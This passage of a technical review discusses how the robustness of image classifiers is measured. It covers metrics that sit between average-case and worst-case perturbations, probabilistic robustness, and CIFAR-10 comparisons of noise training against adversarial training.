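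Roth and colleagues reviewed 74 papers from 2018 to mid-2023 that measured properties such as robustness or fairness in addition to ordinary performance. In 62 of them, researchers tried to improve the measure, and in 48 they checked the effect on other measures. But 59 papers gave no advice on how to use the results during development, and only one gave a concrete recommendation for building a better system overall. The review covered language and other applications as well as images, and it favoured highly cited papers, so these counts are not specific to robustness research.

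The problem could also have legal consequences. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be robust but leaves the details largely to technical standards, and a system that meets the standards is presumed to comply. Roth and colleagues object that this assumes both that every requirement can be measured accurately and that adapting a system to meet the measure won't harm it in other ways. The results for fog and contrast clearly contradict the second assumption.

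The best defence of fixed benchmarks is that without them nobody could compare methods, and Roth and colleagues don't propose abandoning them. They favour evaluations that use several measures and examine ordinary performance more closely, for example on subgroups of the data. For corruptions, that would mean reporting clean accuracy, results for each corruption and results on corruptions not used to develop the method.

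### Targets between the average and the worst case

Some researchers have tried to avoid choosing between random and worst-case perturbations. Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, argue that most people want something in the middle. They draw perturbations $\delta$ from a distribution $\mu$ and measure

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\Big[\big(\mathbb{E}_{\delta \sim \mu}\,[\,L(\theta, x+\delta, y)^q\,]\big)^{1/q}\Big]$$

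With $q = 1$, the measure is the average loss over random perturbations. As $q$ grows, large losses count for more, and in the limit only the largest matters. For example, suppose the loss is 10 for one perturbation in a thousand and 0.01 for the rest. The measure is then 0.02 for $q = 1$, 5.0 for $q = 10$ and 9.3 for $q = 100$.

Random sampling estimates this badly when $q$ is large, because it rarely finds the perturbations that dominate the result. Rice and colleagues therefore start from random perturbations and gradually shift the sampling towards those with high loss, using the gradient as a guide. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and $q = 1000$, 500 random samples gave an estimate of 1.2, while their method gave 5.0. These are its results for perturbations of up to 0.03 per pixel value:

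| Training | $q=1$ | $q=10$ | $q=100$ | $q=1000$ | Loss under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.45 | 0.84 | 2.72 | 4.99 | 18.14 |
| Random perturbations | 0.41 | 0.55 | 1.49 | 3.14 | 14.24 |
| Adversarial | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 1.41 |

Training on random perturbations gave the lowest loss up to $q = 10$, and adversarial training gave the lowest from $q = 100$. Which network looks better therefore depends on $q$, which has no obvious practical meaning. Training directly on this measure helped on MNIST but took too much computation to work well on CIFAR-10.

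Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, chose a target that is easier to interpret. They count an image as a failure only if more than a share $\rho$ of its perturbations cause an error:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{P}_{x \sim p}\Big[\,\mathbb{P}_{\delta \sim \mu}\,[\,x+\delta \in E\,] > \rho\,\Big]$$

Gradient descent can't optimise this directly, so training instead minimises the average loss over the worst share $\rho$ of perturbations, a risk measure also used in finance.

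They also proved that, for linear classifiers on simple Gaussian data, this kind of robustness requires almost no loss of accuracy in high dimensions. For any fixed $\rho$ above zero, the loss shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, while for $\rho = 0$ it does not shrink. The loss is small because random perturbations barely move an image towards the decision boundary, but for the same reason this robustness offers little protection. A random perturbation of length 0.5 moves a CIFAR-10 image only about 0.009 towards a flat boundary, so an image can pass the test with $\rho = 0.01$ while an error lies about 0.02 away.

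Experiments on CIFAR-10 support this. Robey and colleagues' network correctly classified 93.8% of both clean and randomly perturbed images, but only 0.7% under PGD attack. At $\rho = 0.01$, 88.6% of images passed, compared with 82.3% for adversarial training.

Zhang and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion about which training is better. They compared 229 models on seven datasets and found that adversarial training usually beat methods designed for random perturbations, even on random perturbations. They suggest, cautiously, that there may be little practical need for separate methods. However, they scored only the images that each network had classified correctly to begin with. Multiplying by clean accuracy gives the share of all test images that pass, which is in the last column here:

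| Training (CIFAR-10, ResNet-18) | Clean (% correct) | AutoAttack (% correct) | Pass at $\rho=0.01$, of images first classified correctly (%) | Pass, of all images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9 | 0.0 | 89.8 | 85.2 |
| Random noise | 94.2 | 0.0 | 94.9 | 89.4 |
| Worst share of random perturbations | 89.9 | 0.0 | 92.6 | 83.2 |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.8 | 46.3 | 98.0 | 82.2 |
| Hybrid | 86.4 | 44.0 | 98.2 | 84.8 |

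On all test images, simple noise training did best and standard adversarial training did worst. Adversarial training did better than noise training when the random changes were larger. At 0.12 per pixel value, about four times the size used in the table, its average accuracy over all images was roughly 80%, compared with 66% for the noise-trained network. The right choice therefore depends on the size of the expected perturbations and on whether ordinary mistakes count.

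The hybrid method in the last row searches for several adversarial examples near each image and trains on the one with the largest region of errors around it. It balanced the three goals fairly well, but each pass through the data took 160 seconds, compared with 30 for standard adversarial training and 3 for noise training.

A newer method, *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026), gives less weight to extreme perturbations, on the grounds that standard adversarial training overfits to unusual worst cases. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, it was more robust to random perturbations than both standard adversarial training and the hybrid method, especially when the perturbations were large. It was somewhat less accurate under attack than standard adversarial training.

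These comparisons mostly use small, independent changes to pixel values, so a good result does not show that a network can handle fog or blur. The measures can be applied to other kinds of change, though. Rice and colleagues applied theirs to small rotations, crops and changes of scale, and an ordinary network's loss rose from an average of 0.44 to 4.9 at $q = 1000$. Researchers could use the same approach to look for the worst fog or blur within realistic limits.
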